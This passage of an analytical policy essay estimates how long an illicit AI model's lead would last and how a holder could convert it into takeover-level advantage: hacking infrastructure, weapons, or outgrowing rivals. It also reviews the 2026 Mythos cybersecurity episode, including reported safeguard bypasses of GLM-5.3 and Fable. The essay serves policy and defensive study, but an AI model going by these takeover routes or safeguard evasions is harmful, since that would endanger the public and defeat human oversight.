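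Compliant states would do better to continue their research without publishing it. In this example, their pace might stay near 0.8 while the holder's fell to 0.3, and a six-month lead would end after 12 months instead of 30. But secrecy would also prevent researchers in different compliant states from learning from each other's papers, and it would make it harder for inspectors to tell permitted work from cheating.

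### Why one lead fades and another becomes permanent

The model's capability at the end of training matters most if there is a level at which AI can take over research completely. Suppose that compliant states advance at 0.8 times the ordinary pace and the holder at 0.5 times, so that a six-month lead would normally last 20 months. If full automation is eight months of ordinary progress beyond the illicit model, the holder reaches it in month 16, about six weeks before its rivals. If it is 12 months beyond, the holder reaches it in month 24, about six weeks after them.

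The value of those six weeks depends on ρ. Suppose the holder gets there first, and both sides then have enough chips for their first software doubling to take a month. If ρ is 0.7, the holder's software is about twice as good as its rivals' after two and a half months, but only 1.3 times as good after a year. If ρ is 3, it is about 24 times as good after two and a half months and pulling further ahead, and rivals who were six weeks behind might never catch up, unless the holder's software has reached some physical limit by then.

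With a hundredth of its rivals' chips, the same holder would probably lose that race despite starting first. Its rivals would complete their first doubling two and a half months after the holder began, while the holder's first doubling would take between ten months and eight years. To stay ahead, the holder would need more chips or an agreement from its rivals not to use theirs.

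## How long must a lead last to be decisive?

A lead of six months, or even two years, gives its holder nothing permanent unless the holder uses the time to get something its rivals can't take back later. How long that takes depends on what the holder wants, since copying a rival's files is much quicker than building an army.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A smaller advantage can also be decisive if it produces a lasting gain, such as the permanent annexation of a neighbour.

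### Leads in past technology races

Bostrom compares six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The runner-up took 60 months to match missiles with several independently aimed warheads, 49 months to match the fission bomb and 36 months to match the fusion bomb. It took about four months each for satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one month for human spaceflight.

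A lead of four to eight months in AI is therefore not unusual. None of the six leads made the leader permanently dominant, not even the two that lasted more than four years.

A secret lead in a purely mathematical technique, which needed no factories, didn't guarantee dominance either. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secrets without first sharing a key, from the early 1970s. Their lead lasted several years, until academics rediscovered the ideas and published them in 1976 and 1978.

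Bostrom thinks a lead of months could be decisive in AI, because progress might speed up sharply as AI approaches superintelligence. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12. Its rival doesn't enter the final three-month phase until month 15, and the leader could use the three months in between to disable it.

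### How much progress fits into a lead?

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that how much technology advances during a lead matters more than how long the lead lasts. He was answering people who expected AI development to resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with no single project far ahead.

He claims that an industrial-era great power with a 30-year lead over everyone else could have conquered the world. The Germany of 1939, for example, would probably have beaten the entire world of about 1910. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of progress takes between three years and about four months, so a lead of that length might be decisive.

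A six-month lead would equal 30 years of industrial-era progress only if technology were now advancing 60 times as fast as it did then. METR estimates that AI capabilities are improving at twice their earlier pace, which is far less than a 60-fold speedup, and the estimate doesn't cover weapons or industry.

The historical comparison also leaves out manufacturing and training. Over 30 years, the Germany of 1939 had gained newer factories, trained pilots and finished aircraft as well as newer designs. A holder whose model could design the weapons of 2056 would still have to start building them in the factories of 2026.

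Kokotajlo withdrew another part of the argument himself in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. He imagines two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If a strong tailwind, which stands for research that everyone can use, supplies most of both cars' acceleration, the leader's advantage in seconds shrinks a lot.

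Suppose the holder of an illicit model has a six-month lead, and AI research then becomes ten times as fast for everyone. The holder still has the same extra ideas, but its rivals now need only 18 days to find them. Faster progress therefore makes each day of a lead more valuable but leaves the holder fewer days to use it. Eighteen days is long enough for an operation that takes a weekend, but too short for one that needs a new factory.

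Kokotajlo still thinks a lead of four months to three years could be decisive in a fast-moving world, but he is no longer confident that anyone could keep such a lead while progress accelerated. He expects leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology itself, which would help the leader, though he isn't sure this is enough.

### Conversion time

The conversion time, c, has to be shorter than the lead. If the holder starts at once and rivals are catching up, that means

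c < L/(v − s)

In the six-month example, the limit is six months in an ordinary race, or 11 months if compliant states have paused and need five months to detect the model and restart.

Some operations work only while the holder is well ahead. If an attack needs a lead of at least M months, the holder has (L − M)/(v − s) months to carry it out. A hacking campaign that succeeds only against defenders at least three months behind would have to finish in three months, not six.

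A temporary lead can also fail to decide the race. In Gan's simulation, the follower overtakes the leader but doesn't finish first.

### Stealing information and taking over computers

Stealing information requires almost no work outside the computer. AI models are already good enough at hacking to worry governments. The US government put temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5 for that reason, days after its release (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). A capable model might copy a badly defended archive in hours, and the owner can't take the information back.

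Using the information can take much longer. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and still needed four more years to make its own. A stolen weapon design stays useful, but passwords and troop positions soon go out of date, so a copy kept after the lead ends may have lost much of its value.

Taking control of computers is potentially more powerful. Bostrom suggests an AI system with exceptional hacking skills could take over other people's computing power, steal money, or hijack infrastructure and military robots. Breaking in might take days or weeks, but the leader then has to keep its access. Owners who notice can disconnect machines, restore backups and repair the flaw, and they'll be better at all three once they have an equally good model. Nobody has seized a large country's networks,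 so any estimate of how long it would take is guesswork.

Control of computers would therefore usually give only a temporary advantage. The advantage could last if the holder used that control to do something irreversible, such as destroying every copy of its rivals' best models. A holder with only a thousand chips might prefer to steal computing power, which would let it run more copies of its model and improve the model faster. But the owners of a large AI data centre would probably notice if somebody else were using it.

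### Designing and building weapons

A model can design a weapon, but people still have to build and test it. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, and Bostrom notes that the vast majority were construction workers or building operators. Even a perfect bomb design in 1942 would have left most of that work to do.

How much a model shortens the design stage depends on the kind of weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up work that relies on reasoning or simulation much more than work that needs slow or expensive experiments. Better software for existing drones might be ready in weeks. The possible superweapons discussed in Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* also include new forms of electromagnetic pulse, which would presumably need new hardware and many physical tests.

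Production is slower still. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. According to *The industrial explosion*, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. The essay tentatively estimates that a doubling might take about a year if plentiful AI labour directed the work. Even at that rate, the number of robots would grow by only 41% during a six-month lead.

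Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts current drone production at about 16 million a year, so a country that already makes many drones could put better software into a large number of them within months. A group in hiding would first have to buy or build factories, which would give its neighbours time to notice them.

Slow construction also delays the holder's rivals. If a new weapon takes three years to build and rivals start six months after the holder, the holder finishes in month 36 and its rivals in month 42. The holder is then the only one with the weapon for six months, even though its model lost its lead long before. That gap lasts the full six months only if rivals build no faster than the holder. Compliant states would often have far more industry and could finish first.

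A weapon design or stockpile is not a lasting gain in itself, because rivals can eventually produce their own. The holder would have to use the weapon, or threaten to, before rivals had built theirs.

### Outgrowing everyone else

The slowest and seemingly most peaceful route to a decisive lead is economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country in AI could become so rich that no other country mattered. In ordinary growth, two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. But once machines can do all human work, a country can spend its output on more machines, which produce more output. If a larger economy then grows at a faster percentage rate than a smaller one, its lead widens by itself.

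Trade complicates this because a country with a quarter of world output would lose to the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. It would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable shift would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%.

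Rivals could also copy the leader's technology, the objection Forethought takes most seriously. Much of the world's machinery is outside any one country, so the leader's companies would want to sell AI services abroad, which would help foreign factories improve. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

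How long a country would need to outproduce the rest of the world combined depends on how fast a highly automated economy can grow. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. If the rest of the world grew at 3% a year, a country with a quarter of world output would pass the rest combined in about 20 months, and one with a twentieth would need about four and a half years. Either country would first have to automate its economy. At the other extreme, RAND published a separate model in which embracing AI agents adds 3.8 percentage points to growth. At that rate, the country with a quarter of world output would need about 30 years.

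These calculations apply to a large country that leads openly. By the same calculations, a small actor that has broken an international agreement would have poor prospects, because the compliant states would be the larger trading bloc and could refuse to trade with it. Forethought also considers a single company that acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before rivals match its AI. To overtake the $400 trillion of productive capital owned by everyone else, the company would have to double its machinery every month. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, at least immediately after AI can do all human work.

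Sytsma simulates a leading and a following economy 4,000 times, with widely varying assumptions. The leader starts with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasts between 3 and 24 months before it begins to fade. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies converge again, however long the head start. In about half, the leader's income reaches at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years.

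A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common. With quick investment, the gap gets that large in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month one. But whether the gap widens at all depends much more on whether better AI speeds up its own improvement. That feedback is present in 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap. Sytsma drew the assumptions evenly from partly speculative ranges, so these percentages aren't probabilities of real events.

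Even with the feedback, the hundredfold gap takes about ten years on average to develop, which gives rivals time to respond. Sytsma tests a package of measures, including chip restrictions, that begins once the leader's income is five times the follower's. The strongest version prevents a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without the feedback but only 12% of runs with it.

A country might need far less than a hundredfold gap for military dominance. Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological advantage, the same figure Kokotajlo uses.

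An economic lead can also be temporary. Forethought expects the followers to catch up if technology eventually reaches its limits. The leader could make its position permanent by claiming unowned resources before then, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Claiming resources in space would take rockets and a lot of construction, so a lead of months wouldn't be enough.

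### The American nuclear monopoly

Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, and didn't come to dominate the Soviet Union.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs. The table shows the Department of Energy's official count and a higher count from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

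| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

*The inception of the U.S.-led nuclear alliance system* describes a Truman-era plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on about seventy Soviet cities in thirty days. The United States didn't have 133 bombs until 1949, the year its nuclear monopoly ended.

The United States would also have had trouble delivering its atomic bombs. According to Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*, only a handful of modified B-29s could carry them between 1945 and 1948. The same article says that the Manhattan Project had expected to make seven bombs a month but could make only about three at full capacity, and that production slowed further after the war.

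American officers doubted that the bombs would be enough. The *Harmon Report* (1949), a secret assessment completed three months before the first Soviet test, estimated that an initial atomic offensive could kill up to 2.7 million people. It concluded that the attack alone would neither force the Soviet Union to surrender nor critically weaken its leaders' control, and that Soviet industry could recover.

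Political restraint also mattered. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have given up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under the control of an international agency. Stalin rejected it. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage at the time, or could have built one, but that using it would have caused enormous human, moral and political harm.

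Judging by the numbers, restraint seems to explain less about the first three years than about the period that followed. In 1946, the United States could not have carried out the attack its planners later wanted. By 1952, it had 841 nuclear weapons by the official count and was still far ahead, though it was no longer the only country that had them. So it did turn its early lead into a large stockpile, but it built most of that stockpile after its monopoly ended.

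A frontier AI model differs from an atomic bomb in ways that help the holder. Each bomb needed scarce material and could destroy one target, whereas the holder of a model can copy its weights for almost nothing and use it for many kinds of work, including improving the model. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb was possible, but a holder could keep its model secret. It might also find ways to win that kill far fewer people. Bostrom suggests that a power able to disarm every other country without casualties would be much more tempted to do so.

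Other differences make the holder's task harder. In 1945, the United States was the richest country in the world and had just won a war, and its main rival had no nuclear weapons. A holder today might be poor and in hiding, and several of the states it wanted to dominate could destroy its cities.

### Would institutions and deterrents slow a holder down?

Sceptics expect slow institutions to limit the benefit of any lead in software. For *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders, many of whom thought militaries' ability to absorb AI mattered more than the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

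The same paper offers some evidence for this view. By early 2026, the United States had more than five million AI chips, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. Yet this output had not changed the foundations of national power. Either the models weren't good enough or nobody had learned to use them properly, just as early factories gained little by putting electric motors where their steam engines had been.

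Rules and schedules also cause delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that, even during the pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the main trial results. A delay of that length would use up almost a sixth of a six-month lead.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to a decisive lead. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences describes American missile submarines as effectively invisible and apparently invulnerable, and a better AI model doesn't by itself reveal where they are. As long as a rival can retaliate from the sea, the model's holder can't safely invade it, even if the holder controls the rival's networks and outproduces its factories.

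Others reply to the sceptics that a sufficiently capable model removes many of these delays. It could plan operations, write the software and train the staff, so the holder would depend less on the people who were slow to adapt. A small group that answers to nobody can also act without the deliberation a democracy requires. Kokotajlo adds that the holder may not have to fight a large state if it can gain control of that state's government through lobbying and deception. That would need few factories, though it would still depend on how fast people change their minds.

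Even deterrents might not last. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deploys, detection technology would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

That example supports the reply over a decade but not over six months. At ten times the usual speed, six months yields five years of progress in sensing, and somebody must then build the sensors and place them across the oceans. A holder would probably need a lead of years to threaten nuclear-armed states, but it might need only weeks against a country with poor computer security and no nuclear weapons.

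The conversion times below are rough judgements for a state that has some domestic industry and starts using the model immediately.

| Route | Work outside the computer | Plausible conversion time | Does the gain outlast the lead? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of information | Very little to copy it; possibly years of work to exploit it | Days to weeks for the theft | The copy does, but its value often fades | Moderate |
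| Control of computer systems | Little, unless owners cut the machines off | Days to months | Usually not, unless the holder does irreversible damage | Low |
| Weapons design | Prototypes and physical tests | Weeks for software, one to several years for new hardware | Only until rivals build their own, unless the holder uses the weapon first | Low to moderate |
| Military production | Factories, materials and trained people | Months with existing factories, two to six years with new ones | Partly, because rivals also need time to build | Moderate |
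| Economic growth | Automation of most of an economy | Two to ten years if machines can do nearly all work, otherwise decades | Possibly, if the holder can stop others from copying its technology | Low |

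## What did months of restricted access buy in cybersecurity?

Hacking is one of the few uses of an illicit model that could produce results within weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a very capable model, Mythos Preview, to give cyber defenders time. That model was legal, but the episode provides real dates and numbers for some of the assumptions in the six-month example.

### How Anthropic held its model back

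Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks that take advantage of software flaws) by itself. On 7 April, Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The stated reason was that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*).

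Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Within about six weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical in severity.

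On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

The restricted phase ended a week later. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that Anthropic introduced two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to block hacking, so the public got a limited version of the capability 63 days after the first partners got the full one.

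Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. But it said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

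Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) treats the episode as a trial of AI model export controls that the government quickly abandoned.

Those 19 days probably bought defenders very little, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar hacking skills and wasn't covered by the order. While Fable was offline, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and that the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The suspension showed how quickly a government can stop a company that obeys the law. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic disabled the models late that day.

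### How far behind are open models at hacking?

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the first partners got Mythos Preview. The lead over open-weight models matters more for defenders. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off attackers, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

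The low end comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. Their difficulty ranges from suitable for technically minded beginners to requiring more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. CAISI independently reached the same result for GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

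The high end comes from longer exercises in which a model must attack a simulated network by itself. One has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so the models didn't have to avoid detection.

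Epoch AI's estimate is slightly longer. Epoch built a version of its capabilities index for hacking alone, using about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can build exploits. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on this index in October was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release, which scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

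### Has an open-weight model matched the first Mythos?

AISI warned that it couldn't predict this from its July figure, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. At first, the models behind them didn't seem to be catching up. Kimi K3, released in July, beat GLM-5.2, but when AISI and CAISI tested it together, it was far behind the leading American models. The Decoder reports that it failed the hardest levels of ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits.

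GLM-5.3 followed in August. It trailed only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench among the models that Z.ai tested, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because it considered the risk serious, but still published them that month, less than five months after Glasswing began.

Anthropic's researchers conceded that the head start was over. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (29 September 2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free rival look dangerous, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how soon that rival caught up.

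It is still safer to say that GLM-5.3 "nearly matched" Mythos Preview. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026) uses similar wording in its headline, and longer attacks seem to be harder for GLM-5.3. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which AISI had tested it. Epoch AI's index also supports the weaker claim, because a lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview was public.

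A full match may have come in November. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 4th, and its own early benchmark results suggest the model may be better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

| Date in 2026 | Days since first access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos Preview |
| 23 April | 16 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, with similar hacking skills |
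| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic invites about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic introduces Fable 5, with safeguards, for general use |
| 12 June to 1 July | 66 to 85 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the US directive |
| August | under 147 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 4 November | 211 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Defenders had between four and a half and seven months before anyone could download a model of roughly this strength. That is close to the usual lag of open models behind the frontier, and the low end is shorter than Anthropic predicted in June.

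### From finding a flaw to protecting a user

After finding a software flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, tell the people who maintain the software, and write and release a repair (a patch). Users are protected only once they install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, and work piled up at the later steps.

The backlog was worst in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives these figures for serious flaws.

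| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reports a flaw and rates it as serious | 6,202 |
| Human experts have checked it | 1,752 |
| They agree that it is real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic has told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers have patched it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The share was lower across all severities. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 known patches on the same date.

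These numbers understate what the effort achieved because they cover only the first six weeks of the programme. Security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. On average, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch, and each project had received nearly six reports. At that rate, a project fixing one flaw at a time would need about eleven weeks. That is less than a five-month head start, though Anthropic had thousands more flaws to check and report.

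Organisations fix flaws in their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale. A single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The protection gained from a few months of restricted access therefore depends on who maintains the software, and a hospital may rely on some that is patched quickly and some that is patched slowly.

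### When the repair helps the attacker

A patch can also make users less safe for a short time, because anyone who can read the repaired code can work out what was wrong with the old version, which many people are still running. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, therefore normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, as it explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

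Turning a patch into an exploit used to take scarce expertise, which gave users time to update. Anthropic finds that frontier models have largely removed that obstacle. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) measured how quickly and cheaply an open-weight model can now build such exploits. They gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, and allowed it up to 48 hours for each Firefox version.

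It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost over $100,000, because the researchers first had to build a realistic test environment. A similar sum spent attacking Google's Chrome browser produced no working attack, so the result doesn't apply to every well-defended program.

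Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but an attacker who needs one or two days still has several days to spare. Real attackers may be faster than the experiment. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm Dream who saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after the disclosure of a critical flaw. Many organisations take longer than that to approve a patch.

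### How long does a secret flaw stay useful?

The holder of an illicit model could use it to find and stockpile flaws that nobody else knows about. Before AI, such a stockpile would have lost value very slowly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits and found that an exploit and its underlying flaw lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw was first discovered. In a typical year, outsiders independently found only about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile.

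At that rate, a holder of 100 secret flaws would lose about three of them to rediscovery in six months. Losing access to its model for that long would hardly have reduced the value of the flaws it had already found.

AI tools have made rediscovery much more likely, at least in software that somebody scans. If the holder had been hoarding Firefox flaws in early 2026, Mozilla might have fixed many of them in one release without knowing about the hoard. The 6.9-year average is out of date for Firefox, but there is no new average because nobody knows how many of the hoarded flaws Mozilla would have found. Software that nobody scans or updates may be as vulnerable as it was in 2017.

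Firefox also shows how much a weaker model can miss. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview, released about two months after Opus 4.6, led to the 271 fixes in Firefox 150 described in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla had also become better at steering the models in the meantime, so the increase wasn't due only to the newer model. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* reported another batch, some of which may have been in new code.

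Defenders who scanned Firefox with February's best model would therefore probably have missed hundreds of flaws that April's best model could find. Compliant states with only older models would face the same problem if an illicit model were well ahead of theirs. They could fix many flaws, but the ones they missed would tend to be those that only the illicit model's holder could find.

### Was the buffer long enough?

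Anthropic announced Mythos's capability months before it was widely available, which fits well with what Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", the time to prepare before a capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should expect capabilities to spread and use this time to prepare. Because the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling, she argues, stopping its spread for good would require ever more intrusive controls. AISI likewise describes the lag of open models as preparation time for defenders.

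In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already closed the gap, so debating who should have access to Mythos no longer made sense. He was somewhat early, because Kimi K3 was still well behind in July and the first open model to come close was two months away when he wrote. But two months was a short buffer, and an organisation that had done nothing by June would have struggled to do much by the end of August.

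Others doubt that the restriction kept much from attackers. Researchers can find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and the security company Aisle said in June that its own system was already outperforming the model in several tests. These objections apply more to finding flaws than to turning them into working attacks, where Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview made its major advance.

The larger problem is how much time defenders need. Experts interviewed by Axios expect defenders to benefit from AI two to three years after attackers begin to automate. A five-month buffer covers between a seventh and a fifth of that gap. It was long enough for big software companies to fix their most important products, but too short for every hospital and water company to install the fixes.

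### How an illicit model would differ

Anthropic wanted to delay access to Mythos Preview. It chose who could use the model and kept using it itself, so the restriction delayed others but not Anthropic, which had the weights. Containing an illicit model requires delaying whoever holds the weights, and that holder will resist.

Glasswing also worked because defenders could use the model they were preparing for. If inspectors locked an illicit model away, defenders would have only older models, and the Firefox figures suggest they would be much less effective. Inspectors could let defenders run a seized copy, but that would give more people access to the weights. Anthropic also announced its model publicly on the first day, which a secret holder would not do.

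Anthropic's rivals kept training throughout, and they may have learned from its models. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. If AI development had paused worldwide, GLM-5.3 might not have appeared for years. Ordinary criminals would have waited much longer for a tool that strong, and defenders would have had more time to install patches. But the pause would not have reduced the holder's own lead, and five months of patching would have protected people from the holder only where their defenders' older models had found the flaws the holder would have exploited.

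## Does delaying use by months count as success?

Suppose inspectors find and shut down the site where the illicit model is running, and the holder needs four months to get another copy running elsewhere. Whether that delay is a success for the compliant states depends on what they needed the time for.

### Three tests

Under the non-use test, containment succeeds only if nobody ever uses the model. Weights don't wear out, so inspectors would have to destroy every copy or keep them all away from suitable chips indefinitely. A 10% chance each year that someone starts running a surviving copy would add up to a 65% chance within ten years.

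People who mainly fear that the model will escape human control have good reason to insist on this test. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. They think that could take decades, and four months is very little by comparison.

The expiry test is easier to pass because the holder may still use the model eventually, as long as its remaining lead is too small by then to be decisive. Compliant states therefore have to keep advancing during the delay, and someone has to estimate both the lead and how long the holder needs to exploit it.

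Under the purpose test, a delay counts as success only if it lasts long enough for a specific job, such as restarting AI development, negotiating with the holder or repairing vulnerable software, and someone does that job. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, makes the same point about air strikes on nuclear sites: they can gain time, "but to what end?"

Four months is enough for some jobs, such as a quick restart or a fix to a typical open-source project, but hospitals and water companies could need years to install such fixes.

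The notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement could use up the time gained by delaying an illicit model's use. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. That period suits a case where an outsider has only just started building. Once an illicit model has been trained, a four-month delay in its use would gain compliant states nothing if they had to wait four months before resuming development.

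### How much advantage is left after a delay?

The quantities from the six-month example are enough to work out the expiry test. Suppose the delay begins when training ends, and the holder makes no progress while it can't use the model. Compliant states advance at pace v, so after d months the lead has shrunk from L to L − v × d. The holder then gets the model back and advances at pace s. If v is greater than s, its advantage lasts another

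(L − v × d) / (v − s)

months. Containment passes the test if this is shorter than the conversion time, c.

If the holder has a six-month lead, compliant states move at the ordinary pace (v = 1) and the holder moves at half that pace (s = 0.5), the advantage lasts 6/0.5 = 12 months without a delay. A four-month delay cuts the lead to two months, so the advantage lasts 2/0.5 = 4 months. The holder loses eight months of useful time, the first four because it can't run the model and the last four because its rivals catch up in month 8 instead of month 12.

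The table shows how many months of advantage remain after delays of different lengths, always starting from a six-month lead.

| v | s | No delay | 2-month delay | 4-month delay | 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no end | no end | no end | no end |
| 0 | 0 | no end | no end | no end | no end |

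In a full pause, delay doesn't reduce the holder's lead unless compliant states restart during the delay. If the delay lasts four months, and those states take two months to restart and then advance at the ordinary pace for two, the lead falls to four months. A holder with s = 0.5 would then have eight months of advantage left.

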